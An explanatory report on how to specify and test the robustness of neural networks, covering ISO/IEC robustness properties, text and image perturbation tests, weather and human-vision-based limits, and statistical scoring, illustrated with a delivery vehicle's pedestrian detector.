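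The required behaviour usually differs between inputs inside and outside the system's range. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessors, expects a system to process disturbed inputs within its range as correctly as possible, but only to detect inputs that it could not process meaningfully or safely. ISO/IEC likewise accepts that an organisation may achieve robustness by handing control to a human operator when the system detects unsuitable conditions. The assessor then tests whether the system detects those conditions. For example, the delivery vehicle's camera doesn't have to find pedestrians in snow if it reliably detects the snow and the vehicle stops.

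### The four properties

For inputs that the system must process, ISO/IEC offers four properties with which to describe the required behaviour.

**Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. ISO/IEC recommends it for decisions such as classification and identification, where the tester can check whether one answer holds for every input in a stated set. The draft of Part 3 suggests adding more and more random noise to an input, or rotating and mirroring an image. The tester has to know in advance that the answer should stay the same, as it does for a mirrored pedestrian but not for a road sign whose arrow is reversed by mirroring. In Part 2, ISO/IEC advises against using stability for chaotic systems, in which a tiny change in the input can properly lead to a very different output.

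**Sensitivity** is how much a network's output varies when its input changes. It suits networks that produce numbers, and the requirement is usually a limit on the variation. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI agency, gives the example of an insulin pump, whose dose must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits despite small changes in the readings. The draft of Part 3 also applies the term to changes in a network's confidence. A note in Part 2 states that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when the input change is informative, but the definition above it implies the opposite. The note looks like a slip, and an assessor should rely on the definition.

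**Relevance** concerns the reasons for an output. The assessor ranks the inputs by their influence on the result and compares the ranking with what the developers expect. A network that recognises vehicles might have to base its answer on the wheels, and one that predicts engine faults might have to react to an overheating alarm. ISO/IEC recommends this property for tasks that people can also do, because people can then judge the reasons.

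ISO/IEC warns, however, that two networks can have very different rankings that are both acceptable, and that the experts may disagree. It recommends deciding in advance how to resolve conflicts, for example by a vote. But a vote can't show that a detector which looks mainly at legs is safer than one which looks mainly at heads. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC adds that such an analysis is valid for only one input at a time. Generalising from it is difficult and amplifies the bias of the people who interpret the results.

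**Reachability** is whether a system that acts on its surroundings can get into a certain state, which may be a goal or a failure, through a sequence of decisions. In ISO/IEC's example, a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions must never steer into any of a set of collision states. Testing this requires a model of the surroundings that describes the effect of each action. If the surroundings involve chance, the result is the probability of reaching the state.

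The delivery vehicle shows why this differs from stability. At full speed, it has almost three seconds to notice a person 40 metres away, and a camera that takes ten pictures per second would take nearly 30 in that time. One missed detection hardly matters, but 30 in a row could kill someone. If each picture carried an independent 10 percent risk of a miss, 30 consecutive misses would practically never happen. But the pictures are not independent, because a dark coat against a dark wall stays dark in all of them.

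Testing finds sequences that lead to a dangerous state only by luck or great effort. ISO/IEC warns in the draft that a tester can overlook them, and that the probability of missing one is hard to estimate. It recommends statistical tests of reachability only where the output has few dimensions and the tester can run enough sequences.

The makers could combine the chosen changes and properties in a table like this one, whose figures are illustrative.

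| Change | Amount | Required behaviour | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Up to 10 mm per hour | The detector still finds each person it finds in dry weather | Stability |
| Darker image | Up to 20% | The estimated distance changes by at most 0.5 m | Sensitivity |
| Different street behind the person | Three streets in the town | The person's outline influences the result more than the background | Relevance |
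| Rain during a whole approach | 10 mm per hour, starting 40 m away | The vehicle stops before it reaches the person | Reachability |
| Snow | Any | The system recognises the snow and the vehicle stops | None; this is a test of out-of-range detection |

Two suppliers can fill in the same table with results that a buyer cannot compare. For comparisons on any of the first three properties, ISO/IEC requires the networks to perform the same task, and the assessor to use the same set of inputs and prove the same objective for each network.

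### Closed and open questions

A tester can ask whether the detector keeps its answer when the picture becomes up to 20 percent darker, or how much darker the picture can become before the answer changes. ISO/IEC calls the first question closed and the second open. A pass-or-fail decision requires a closed question. An open question is more useful during development, because its answer shows how much margin a detector has and lets a team compare two detectors that would both pass.

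Open questions are easy to answer wrongly. A detector may fail when a picture becomes 25 percent darker and succeed again at 30 percent, so the largest change that it survived can be misleading. The tester should look for the smallest change that causes a failure. Wang and colleagues describe a formal version of this quantity, called pointwise robustness. For a network F and an input x, it is

ρ(F, x) = inf {δ ≥ 0 : F(x′) ≠ F(x) for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ}.

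Here x′ is a changed input, ‖x′ − x‖ measures how far it is from the original, and "inf" means, roughly, the smallest value. A failure at 25 percent shows that ρ is at most 25 percent, but some untested change of 12 percent might also cause a failure.

### Local and global properties

The quantity ρ belongs to one particular picture. A property of this sort is local, because it covers only the surroundings of a chosen input. In ISO/IEC's example, a network has correctly recognised a car, and the requirement is that it also recognise every version of that picture turned by up to five degrees. In general, a network is locally robust at x, up to a distance δ, if

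‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ⇒ F(x′) = F(x)

for every x′. A global property has to hold for all possible inputs. Global properties are much harder to specify for a camera than for an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, whose inputs have a meaning of their own, because nobody can say which values of pixel number 40,312 are valid.

A useful classifier also can't satisfy the local formula everywhere. If a tester fades a pedestrian out of a picture in thousands of tiny steps, the detector should output "pedestrian" at the beginning and "nobody" at the end, so its output must change between two almost identical pictures.

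Wang and colleagues found no agreed definition of global robustness, but they describe two approaches. Some researchers require only that the network's numerical outputs, such as its confidence, change by no more than a small amount ε. Others allow the network to give no answer near the boundary, so that a strip at least δ wide separates any two regions with different answers. A vehicle may still need to brake when its detector gives no answer, so the makers must decide what the vehicle does then. A supplier that claims global robustness should say which definition it uses.

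AESIA wants providers of systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk to verify both local and global robustness. It suggests overcoming the limits of local tests by making them as extensive as possible. More tests will find more weak points, but even tests on 10,000 pictures support conclusions only about the small neighbourhood around each one. In use, the system will also have to process pictures of pedestrians that were not in the test set.

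### Changes to text

A tester can make a picture 10 percent darker but can't make a sentence 10 percent sadder, because the attributes of text are often not numerical and there is nothing halfway between two words. Testers can count edits instead, but the count doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Replacing one letter turns "the brakes are now working" into "the brakes are not working", while replacing a dozen words with good synonyms may leave the meaning unchanged.

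Even a familiar name can cover different edits. One tester may create "typos" by swapping letters and another by deleting them. *perturber* (2026), a software library that catalogues 68 text perturbations, proposes that researchers cite a named edit as they cite a dataset. An assessor can achieve much the same by recording the exact rule, the share of characters or words it affects, and the program that applies it.

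ISO/IEC takes its examples of text tests from CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues developed in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) to test language software. CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test consists of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test, which corresponds to stability, makes a change to the input that should not affect the output. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

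The draft of Part 3 borrows three examples. In the first two, a tester swaps neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address to a social media post, and checks that the output stays the same. The third is for a system that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The tester adds a positive sentence and checks that the system's confidence in "positive" does not fall by more than a set amount. Ribeiro and colleagues set this amount at 0.1.

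The researchers tried these tests in November 2019 on three commercial services, using messages to airlines. The services failed between 5.6 and 10.4 percent of the typing-error tests and between 9.6 and 24.8 percent of the web-address tests. When the researchers added negative sentences such as "You are lame", one service judged the message more positive in 34.6 percent of cases. The figures describe old software, but they show why a team also needs directional tests, since a program that calls every message positive passes every invariance test.

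Tests of this kind are popular because they compare two outputs, so nobody has to write down the correct answer for each text. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 rules from earlier papers, each pairing a change in the text with its expected effect on the output. Most rules require the output to stay the same, but some require it to change, for example when a word is replaced with its opposite.

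Some of the rules are hard to reconcile. One requires a system that judges sentiment to give the same result when the tester reverses the case of every letter. Another requires it to judge the sentiment as stronger when the tester puts nouns and adjectives in capitals. Both rules put the nouns and adjectives of a lower-case message in capitals, so the behaviour counted as correct depends on which rule the tester chose.

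### When the change alters the correct answer

AESIA's example of a text test uses a system that sorts incoming reports into true and false ones. The agency is particularly concerned that a few words could cause the system to dismiss a true report. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports and uses a broad collection of Spanish words to randomly change 5 percent of the words in each. It then compares how the system responds to the altered and original reports. AESIA calls this a sensitivity test, but the "uniform response" it wants is what ISO/IEC calls stability. The example sets no limit on how many classifications may change.

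The procedure has a more serious flaw. In a report of 200 words, a change of 5 percent affects ten. Suppose that five of the 200 words are decisive, such as "stole", "not" or the name of the day on which a shop was closed. If the program picks words at random, the probability that it changes at least one of the five is about

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

So in almost a quarter of the altered reports, the original answer may no longer be correct. A system might be right to change its classification of such a report, and might have missed something important if it doesn't. Random substitution also produces sentences that no human would write, so the test partly measures how the system reacts to nonsense. The provider could restrict the changes to spelling errors and words that don't affect whether a report is true, which would also suit AESIA's purpose better.

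Other researchers have run into the same problem with more careful substitutions. In *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, one attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which reversed the correct judgement of the text. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a language model that marks students' answers and found that synonyms reduced its performance more than typing errors did. In the two cases the researchers examined, the synonym had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so the lower mark may have been deserved.

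Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4 and two other older models, using 36 of their rules, and the average failure rate was 18 percent. They checked 937 of the failures by hand, and only about 62 percent were real faults, according to Terragni (2026) in *From Untestable to Testable*. If the same share held for all the failures, the true rate would be about 11 percent. Some false alarms occurred because the edit had changed the meaning, and others because both outputs were acceptable or the program that compared them had misjudged their similarity.

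Severe changes to images cause the same problem. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the fifth severity level of a well-known set of image corruptions because the object is often no longer visible. If a tester darkens a street image until no human could see the pedestrian, it is no longer reasonable to require a camera system to detect one.

Choosing the edits carefully reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), people read texts with changes, mostly to single characters, that should have kept the meaning. They judged that 94 percent were still understandable and meant the same. But if a system fails 5 percent of such tests, all its failures could be among the other 6 percent of texts, so someone has to read the failures before anyone counts them.

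## Why robustness is hard to specify for cameras and other sensors

When a text system fails a test, someone can read the altered sentence and decide whether its meaning changed. The makers of the delivery vehicle can check altered street pictures the same way, but they can't check every picture the camera will take. To cover those, they need a rule that states which pictures contain a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write one.

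### Pedestrians and pixels

The camera and its network form a perception component, which turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian at 20 metres". Engineers usually specify a component by describing its possible inputs and the correct output for each. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asked what such a specification could be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, called writing one "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

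*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that defining a pedestrian as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs only replaces one undefined concept with four others. The network receives brightness values, and there is no rule for which patterns of brightness make a leg. The definition would also exclude a person whose legs are behind a parked car.

*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) points out that every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few make sense and nobody can describe which ones. To check whether a detector found all the pedestrians in a picture, a tester also has to know where they are. The paper adds that a program that could extract this information without mistakes would already be a perfect detector, and the makers could install it in the vehicle instead.

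A single pixel has no meaning on its own. ISO/IEC acknowledges that global properties are harder to define for pixel inputs than for the inputs of an aircraft's collision-avoidance system.

Nor does it help that the set of possible images is finite, which is all that ISO/IEC's definition of a "bounded domain" requires. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 colour values, so the number of possible images is

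256^150,528 ≈ 10^362,507.

A computer that had checked a billion images per second since the Big Bang would have finished only about 4 × 10^26. "All colour images of this size" is a bounded range, but a tester can't use it to decide which pictures to collect.

Makers can avoid defining a pedestrian by starting from pictures that people have already labelled and specifying which changes to a picture should not affect the system's answer. They can limit those changes in terms of pixel values, a physical quantity such as the amount of rain, or the effect on human viewers.

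### Distance in pixel space

A limit on pixel values is the easiest to write down. The tester measures how far an altered picture x′ is from the original x. One measure counts the altered pixels, another takes the largest change to any single value, and a third combines all the changes into a straight-line distance:

‖x′ − x‖ = √((x′₁ − x₁)² + (x′₂ − x₂)² + …).

Standards makers can require local robustness within a small distance of each input, which a computer can test and sometimes prove. The method suits faint sensor noise and attacks that people can't see. But it assumes that pictures a small distance apart have the same meaning.

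That assumption often fails. With the focal length used earlier, a child 1.1 metres tall and 40 metres away is about 28 pixels high and perhaps 10 wide. Changing those 280 pixels, or 0.03 percent of a million-pixel picture, could erase the child, while a passing cloud changes almost every pixel but leaves the child in the picture.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues give similar examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which put the new picture at a straight-line distance of 19 from the original. Random noise of the same size left a picture of a goldfinch. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, darkening every value in a 224 by 224 picture by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39. That is about twice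 the distance produced by the pineapple, yet the darker picture would still clearly show a goldfinch. Rotation also changes pixels throughout a picture, but according to *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024), people looking at natural images notice it only from about 3.6 degrees.

Because of this mismatch, even a valid proof can guarantee the wrong thing. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network that was proven to keep its correct answer for 87 percent of its test digits even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered digits by hand within that limit. People gave 88 percent of the altered digits a new label. Because the network kept its original answers, as the proof guaranteed, its labels matched theirs on only 12 percent.

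A smaller limit avoids this fault, but the network may still fail on harmless changes beyond it. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect measure of distance is as hard as the original task of labelling the pictures, because such a measure would put any two pictures of pedestrians closer together than a picture of a pedestrian and a picture of an empty street. A program could then label every picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example. The experiments with proofs used handwritten digits because, at the time, researchers could train strongly robust networks for no other image task, but the theorem also applies to photographs.

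### Limits on rain, fog and light

Operators can measure a physical quantity outside the computer, which they can't do with pixel distance. If the range table allows rain up to 10 millimetres per hour, the operator can compare that limit with a rain gauge reading.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues take this idea furthest by writing the specification in terms of a simulator's settings. Let s be a list of settings, such as the weather and the position of each pedestrian, let g(s) be the picture that the simulator draws, and let f be the network. The requirement then has the form

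for every s, Φ(s, f(g(s))) is true,

where Φ might mean "the network reports every pedestrian listed in s". Nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels, because the simulator already contains a definition. The researchers proved a property of this kind for a toy driving network. Such a proof covers every picture the simulator can draw, but no real person who looks different from the simulated ones.

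Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, applied physical limits to real photographs. They took 7,481 labelled road pictures and added fog, rain, snow and darkness by computer, so that the traffic stayed the same while the weather changed. In their fog, the share of light that reaches the camera from an object d metres away is

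e^(−0.06 × s × d),

where s is the fog's intensity between 0 and 1. At half intensity, about 30 percent of the light arrives from 40 metres. The researchers tested three vehicle detectors and required a score of at least 0.65 on a scale that counts both missed vehicles and false alarms.

On clear pictures the detectors scored 0.782, 0.734 and 0.699. In half-intensity fog with the darkest setting, they scored 0.643, 0.663 and 0.667, and only the first, which was the best in clear weather, failed the requirement. Overall, it still met the requirement in the most weather settings, 3,007 of 4,201, against 2,266 and 489 for the others. When the researchers used one detector's limits to predict whether another would pass, they were wrong in 34.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.95 percent when they used the second detector's own limits. If the makers of the delivery vehicle replace the network,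 they therefore have to measure the weather limits again.

The limits also depend on the scene. The same fog can hide a grey coat against a grey wall but barely obscure a red one against snow. Li and colleagues used similar pictures from the same drive to predict passes and failures on a new picture. They were right 78 percent of the time, and 82 percent after four tests on the new picture. A physical limit also does not settle how much fog a detector should be able to handle.

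### Simulated weather and real weather

Testers cannot schedule natural rain at an exact intensity, such as 10 millimetres per hour, and collections of real bad-weather pictures remain small. One of them, Foggy Driving, contains 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). Testers therefore simulate weather with software or sprinklers.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether pictures altered by software can stand in for pictures taken in real bad conditions. They took many networks that divide street scenes into roads, people, cars and so on, and ran each one on real pictures taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and on clear pictures with artificial changes of medium severity. They then calculated how closely the networks' scores on the two kinds of picture rose and fell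 together, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial changes are a reliable substitute on average, though not for every type of weather. The table supports using the average to compare networks. But artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did, so a change doesn't necessarily test the condition it is named after. Even a correlation of 1 would only show that the same networks do well in both tests. A network could still lose 5 points in artificial snow and 20 in real snow, so the makers of the delivery vehicle can't use the artificial figure as an estimate of the real loss.

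More careful simulation may narrow the gap between simulated and real conditions. *FogDrive* (2026) provides simulated driving scenes with three calibrated densities of fog, but it comes with a warning to check results against real measurements before applying them to real fog. It also has no pedestrian labels yet.

Sprinklers may not produce the rainfall intensity they are set to. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from two European test facilities. At one, settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. At the other, a setting of 175 produced about 139. Drop size also matters. In one experiment the paper describes, a laser scanner detected fewer points on a target as the rain grew heavier, then partly recovered at the heaviest setting, apparently because different nozzles had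 changed the drops and the spray pattern.

Xia and colleagues also measured artificial rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. At a single setting, the rain along one path was equivalent to 11.5 millimetres of real rain per hour, and the rain along another to 8.3. The delivery vehicle's limit is 10, so a test on the second path would not reach it. The makers should measure the rain along the line between the camera and the pedestrian. An ISO working group is developing methods for testing sensors in bad weather, and these methods may eventually settle such details.

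### Requirements drawn from human vision

If physical limits don't determine how much change a detector should tolerate, human performance might. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a network should withstand any change within a range found by testing human viewers. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) developed this into a complete procedure.

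They first chose which image changes to test. From a checklist of 1,470 hazards in computer vision, they kept the 954 that a change to a single picture could represent. Of 50 changes available in software, 45 matched a hazard and 31 could vary continuously. They tested eight of these.

Next they needed a scale. The setting in the software is a poor one, because brightening a dark picture reveals objects while brightening a pale one hides them. Hu and colleagues used an existing measure called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of a picture's visual information survives a change. They defined the visual change as

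Δ = 1 − VIF,

or as 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. A value near 1 means that almost all the information has gone.

About 2,000 people then looked at photographs online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the viewer had to choose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each of the eight changes, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures and collected five judgements per picture, for a total of 80,000 judgements. They sorted the pairs by amount of visual change, smoothed the results, and used a statistical test to find the point where people did significantly worse than on the originals. Changes up to that point form the human-tolerated range.

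Hu and colleagues wrote two requirements for this range:

- Correctness-preservation: the network's accuracy on altered pictures must be at least as high as on the originals.
- Prediction-preservation: the network must keep its original answer as often as it does when the pictures have barely changed.

Only correctness-preservation needs correct labels, so a team can check prediction-preservation on unlabelled pictures from the street. Each requirement has its own limit on Δ:

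| Change | Limit for correctness | Limit for same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in colour values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For brightness, a worked example elsewhere in the paper gives 0.80 and 0.86. People could recognise cars even when blur removed nearly all the information, as measured on this scale. With altered contrast, their accuracy held until the change reached 0.77, but individual answers began to change at 0.28, so new errors and new correct answers must have roughly cancelled out.

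The limits stayed the same when the researchers recalculated them from random subsets of 60 percent of the pictures, but they don't carry over to other kinds of pictures. The limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 for a collection of low-resolution images. So the makers of the delivery vehicle would need a new experiment with pictures from their own camera and town.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. This sounds worse than it is. On the ordinary photographs, the networks' accuracy fell by only about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. To pass, a network's shortfall plus 1.645 times its standard deviation had to be zero or less. For a well-known network called ResNet50 under noise, the sum was

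0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145.

It would have failed by 0.01 even with no shortfall. Its accuracy on the originals was 99.5 percent, so with the same standard deviation it would have needed more than 100 percent on the altered pictures to pass. The networks for tiny images had more serious problems, and the accuracy of one fell from 99.4 to 91.3 percent when the contrast changed.

A network can rank differently on the two requirements. Under JPEG compression, one network ranked second of seven for correctness, getting 96.6 percent of altered pictures right, but last for keeping its predictions, with only 93.7 percent unchanged. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this instability.

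Recognising a car in a photograph is simpler than finding every pedestrian in a street. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method by splitting detection into locating an object and naming it:

precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of naming what was located.

A network that meets the separate requirements for locating and naming objects also meets the overall requirement, but a network that meets the overall requirement may still fail one of the separate ones. In a test of detecting people, two detectors had the same overall score of 0.39. The first scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for naming, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. The second may be safer for a vehicle that brakes for any obstacle, because it is better at locating.

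### Objections to the human yardstick

Safety may require a detector to outperform human vision. If the input range ends where people begin to fail, it excludes cases such as a child in dark clothes whom most drivers would miss, and detecting such cases is a good reason to install a detector. Hu and colleagues treat human performance as a minimum, so makers can add stricter requirements based on the vehicle's task.

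Some networks already exceed people in places. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, compared 21 networks with 7,718 people on 14 kinds of change. They drew a curve of accuracy against visual change for each, and calculated

1 − (area by which people lead) ÷ (area under the people's curve),

which equals 1 if the network is at least as accurate as people throughout. Under Gaussian noise no network reached 1, but the best three beat people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. The gap was largest for blur. People also coped about equally well with different types of noise, while the networks did not, so a network's success with one type is weak evidence about another.

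CLIP, a multimodal model that matches pictures with text, was one of the 21 networks but not among the best three under noise. The researchers gave it the phrase "a picture of" followed by each category's name. For such a model, the wording is part of the system under test, so an assessor should record it along with the camera settings.

People also make mistakes. *Psych-Occlusion* (2024) found that people got worse at finding partly hidden persons in aerial pictures as the distance grew and more of the body was hidden. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, every network gave more consistent answers than people when the noise was slight. This doesn't disqualify people as a standard for Hu and colleagues, who use them only to decide how large a change to test. The required accuracy is the network's own accuracy on unaltered pictures, so the makers also have to set a minimum for that.

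Seeing an image flash on a screen for 200 milliseconds is also very different from driving. Hu and colleagues chose such a short flash to make the comparison with machines fair, since it gives people little time to reconsider. A longer look would probably help people and widen the tolerated range, making the requirement harder for a machine to meet. But participants knew that they were looking for cars, whereas a driver may be tired or looking elsewhere. The experiment therefore can't show that a detector sees as well as a driver.

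The measure of visual change works for noise, blur and colour, but not for rotation or a new camera position. Hu and colleagues also varied each software setting evenly, although heavy snow matters more in Norway than in Singapore.

### Disputed labels

All three approaches depend on correctly labelled pictures, but people don't always agree on the labels. Tramèr and colleagues accepted a new label for an altered digit only if more than 70 percent of viewers chose it. With five viewers, that means at least four. If three of five see a pedestrian in a rainy picture, the picture gets no label under this rule, and a test based on the rule would leave it out. For a vehicle, counting the picture as showing a pedestrian would be more sensible, because braking for a shadow usually does less harm than hitting a person.

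Even when people agree about the scene, the labelling rules affect the result. Li and colleagues show a night-time image in which a detector drew a nearly perfect box around a train but labelled it a bus, with a confidence of 0.999. This counts as an error if objects must be labelled by vehicle type, but not if they need only be labelled as large obstacles.

Their own test ignored vehicles less than 25 pixels tall. The same rule in a pedestrian test would exclude a 0.9-metre-tall toddler 40 metres away, who would appear about 23 pixels tall. The makers should write down such rules before the test and apply them to every detector they compare.

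### From missed pictures to harm

A detector that misses the same person in many consecutive pictures is far more dangerous than one that misses different people for a moment each, but both can have the same score.

Hardly any of the methods above would reveal the difference, because they assess pictures one at a time. Hu and colleagues removed hazards involving time from their checklist, since a change to one picture can't represent them. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) argues that many of the most important properties concern time, such as object permanence (a person who walks behind a van still exists). Methods for proving properties of image networks did not account for such properties.

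The makers could add their own requirement that, within 40 metres, the detector never miss the same person in more than five consecutive pictures. At ten pictures per second, five pictures take half a second, in which the vehicle travels about four metres at full speed. To test this, the makers would need recordings of whole approaches with every person labelled in every picture, which cost far more than separate photographs.

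Errors of the same size can have different consequences. Suppose a vehicle brakes when its detector estimates that a pedestrian is 20 metres away, and that it needs 16 metres to stop at full speed. If the detector overestimates the distance by 5 metres, the vehicle starts braking 15 metres away and hits the pedestrian. If it underestimates by 5 metres, the vehicle brakes early and loses a little time. At half speed the vehicle needs only about 5 metres to stop, so even the overestimate is harmless. A limit on the average error would count all three errors equally.

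Engineers therefore have to connect the camera's output to the vehicle's behaviour. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) studies this connection in a simple system that combines a learned pedestrian detector with a conventional braking controller. The safety requirement applies to the whole system. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) warns that perceiving a pedestrian, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision need different kinds of requirement, and that moving between them is difficult.

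Existing vehicle standards offer little help. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) notes that the main vehicle safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, assume complete and well-defined requirements, and that the industry has no standard procedure for arguing that AI-based perception is safe. Relying on road testing alone is impractical, since validating a function such as motorway driving could take 6.62 billion kilometres.

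Engineers can work around the missing definition by starting from the harm they want to prevent. *VERIFAI* tests the perception component inside a simulated vehicle and checks a requirement on the whole system, such as keeping a safe distance. Engineers can also work backwards from such a requirement to the perception errors they can allow. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) does this with "perception contracts", which assign a set of acceptable outputs to each true situation. The real component's outputs must always fall within the set, and the vehicle must stay safe whichever output from the set it receives.

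In the braking example, the contract would allow the detector to overestimate the distance by up to 4 metres at full speed, because 20 − 4 = 16, and by up to 15 metres at half speed. It could allow the detector to briefly miss a person 35 metres away, but not one 17 metres away. The makers would no longer have to choose a single error limit for every situation or define a pedestrian in pixels.

Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated aircraft landing. But the makers would still have to show that the detector's outputs stay within the allowed set, and they can check this only for the conditions they have tested. If they tested only in dry weather, the contract gives no assurance for rain.

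## Scoring robustness by testing

Once the makers have chosen the changes to test and the behaviour to require, they run the detector on thousands of pictures and summarise the results in a robustness score. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 describes five families of score.

| Score | Calculation | Data needed | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Performance in normal conditions minus performance under the change | Labelled data for both conditions | A pass-or-fail decision about average performance |
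| Share of failed test cases | Failed cases ÷ all cases | Cases with a stated expected response, often without labels | A pass-or-fail decision about one specified behaviour |
| Estimated distance to the nearest failure | Lead of the top answer ÷ steepest slope nearby | Single inputs and many measurements around each | Comparison of models |
| Probability of failure | Random sampling around an input | Single inputs and a model of the noise | A pass-or-fail decision, if the noise model is realistic |
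| Curvature of the output | How sharply the outputs bend as the input changes | Training data and the network's outputs | Comparison of models |

For the estimated distance and the curvature, ISO/IEC recommends comparing models and advises against using the score alone as an absolute assessment.

### Ordinary sets, matched pairs and contrasting sets

The draft also distinguishes three kinds of test data. An ordinary set, or "common dataset", contains inputs like those the system will receive in use. The tester usually creates changed versions of these inputs by computer, such as by adding noise to street pictures. Many of these tests are metamorphic and need no labels.

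Matched pairs show each scene twice, once in normal conditions and once under the change, with no other difference. Testers can make the second picture from the first, or search existing recordings for two pictures that match. Matching is difficult with real weather, because pedestrians move before the weather changes. The makers of the delivery vehicle could instead photograph a dummy at a marked spot on a dry day and again on a wet one.

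Contrasting sets are two separate collections, such as recordings of pedestrians on dry days and recordings of other pedestrians in rain. They can differ in size and source, but ISO/IEC requires the main difference between them to be the condition under test.

That requirement is easy to break by accident. Suppose a detector finds 98 percent of nearby pedestrians and 88 percent of distant ones, whatever the weather. If 10 percent of the people in the dry set are distant, it finds

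0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 88 = 97 percent.

If 40 percent of the people in the rainy set are distant, the system finds 94 percent of all the people in that set. The test would show a drop of three percentage points even though rain has no effect. The makers can reduce this risk by comparing the two sets band by band, using the attributes in their range table.

### Performance drop

The performance drop is the simplest score, but it depends on how the tester measures performance. In rain, a detector that mistakes wet reflections for people might report so many pedestrians that its detection rate stays high. The makers therefore also need a score for false alarms.

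Suppose an improved version of the detector finds 1,940 of 2,000 pedestrians in dry weather and 1,880 of 2,000 in rain. These numbers are illustrative. The drop is

97.0 − 94.0 = 3.0 percentage points.

Another 4,000 pedestrians would give a slightly different result. If the two sets are independent, the standard error, which measures this random variation, is

√(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 2,000 + 0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0065,

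or 0.65 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured drop, from about 1.7 to 4.3 points. If the makers repeated the whole test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true drop. Whether 3.0 points is good enough depends on the pass mark.

In Part 1, ISO/IEC says that a statistical assessment needs, among other things, a suitable statistical test. The draft of Part 3 only compares the measured drop in performance with the pass mark, so an assessor may have to ask for the confidence interval.

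The calculation changes if the makers use matched pairs. When they add rain to the dry pictures by computer, they test the same 2,000 people twice, and someone in a dark coat against a dark wall is hard to find both times. Only the people whose result changed affect the drop. Let b be the number of people the detector found in dry weather but lost in rain, c the number it missed in dry weather but found in rain, and n the number of pairs. Then

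drop = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n.

The totals of 1,940 and 1,880 show that b − c is 60, but they don't reveal b + c. Several intervals are therefore possible:

| Lost in rain (b) | Gained in rain (c) | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 2.3 to 3.7 points |
| 70 | 10 | 2.1 to 3.9 points |
| 120 | 60 | 1.7 to 4.3 points |

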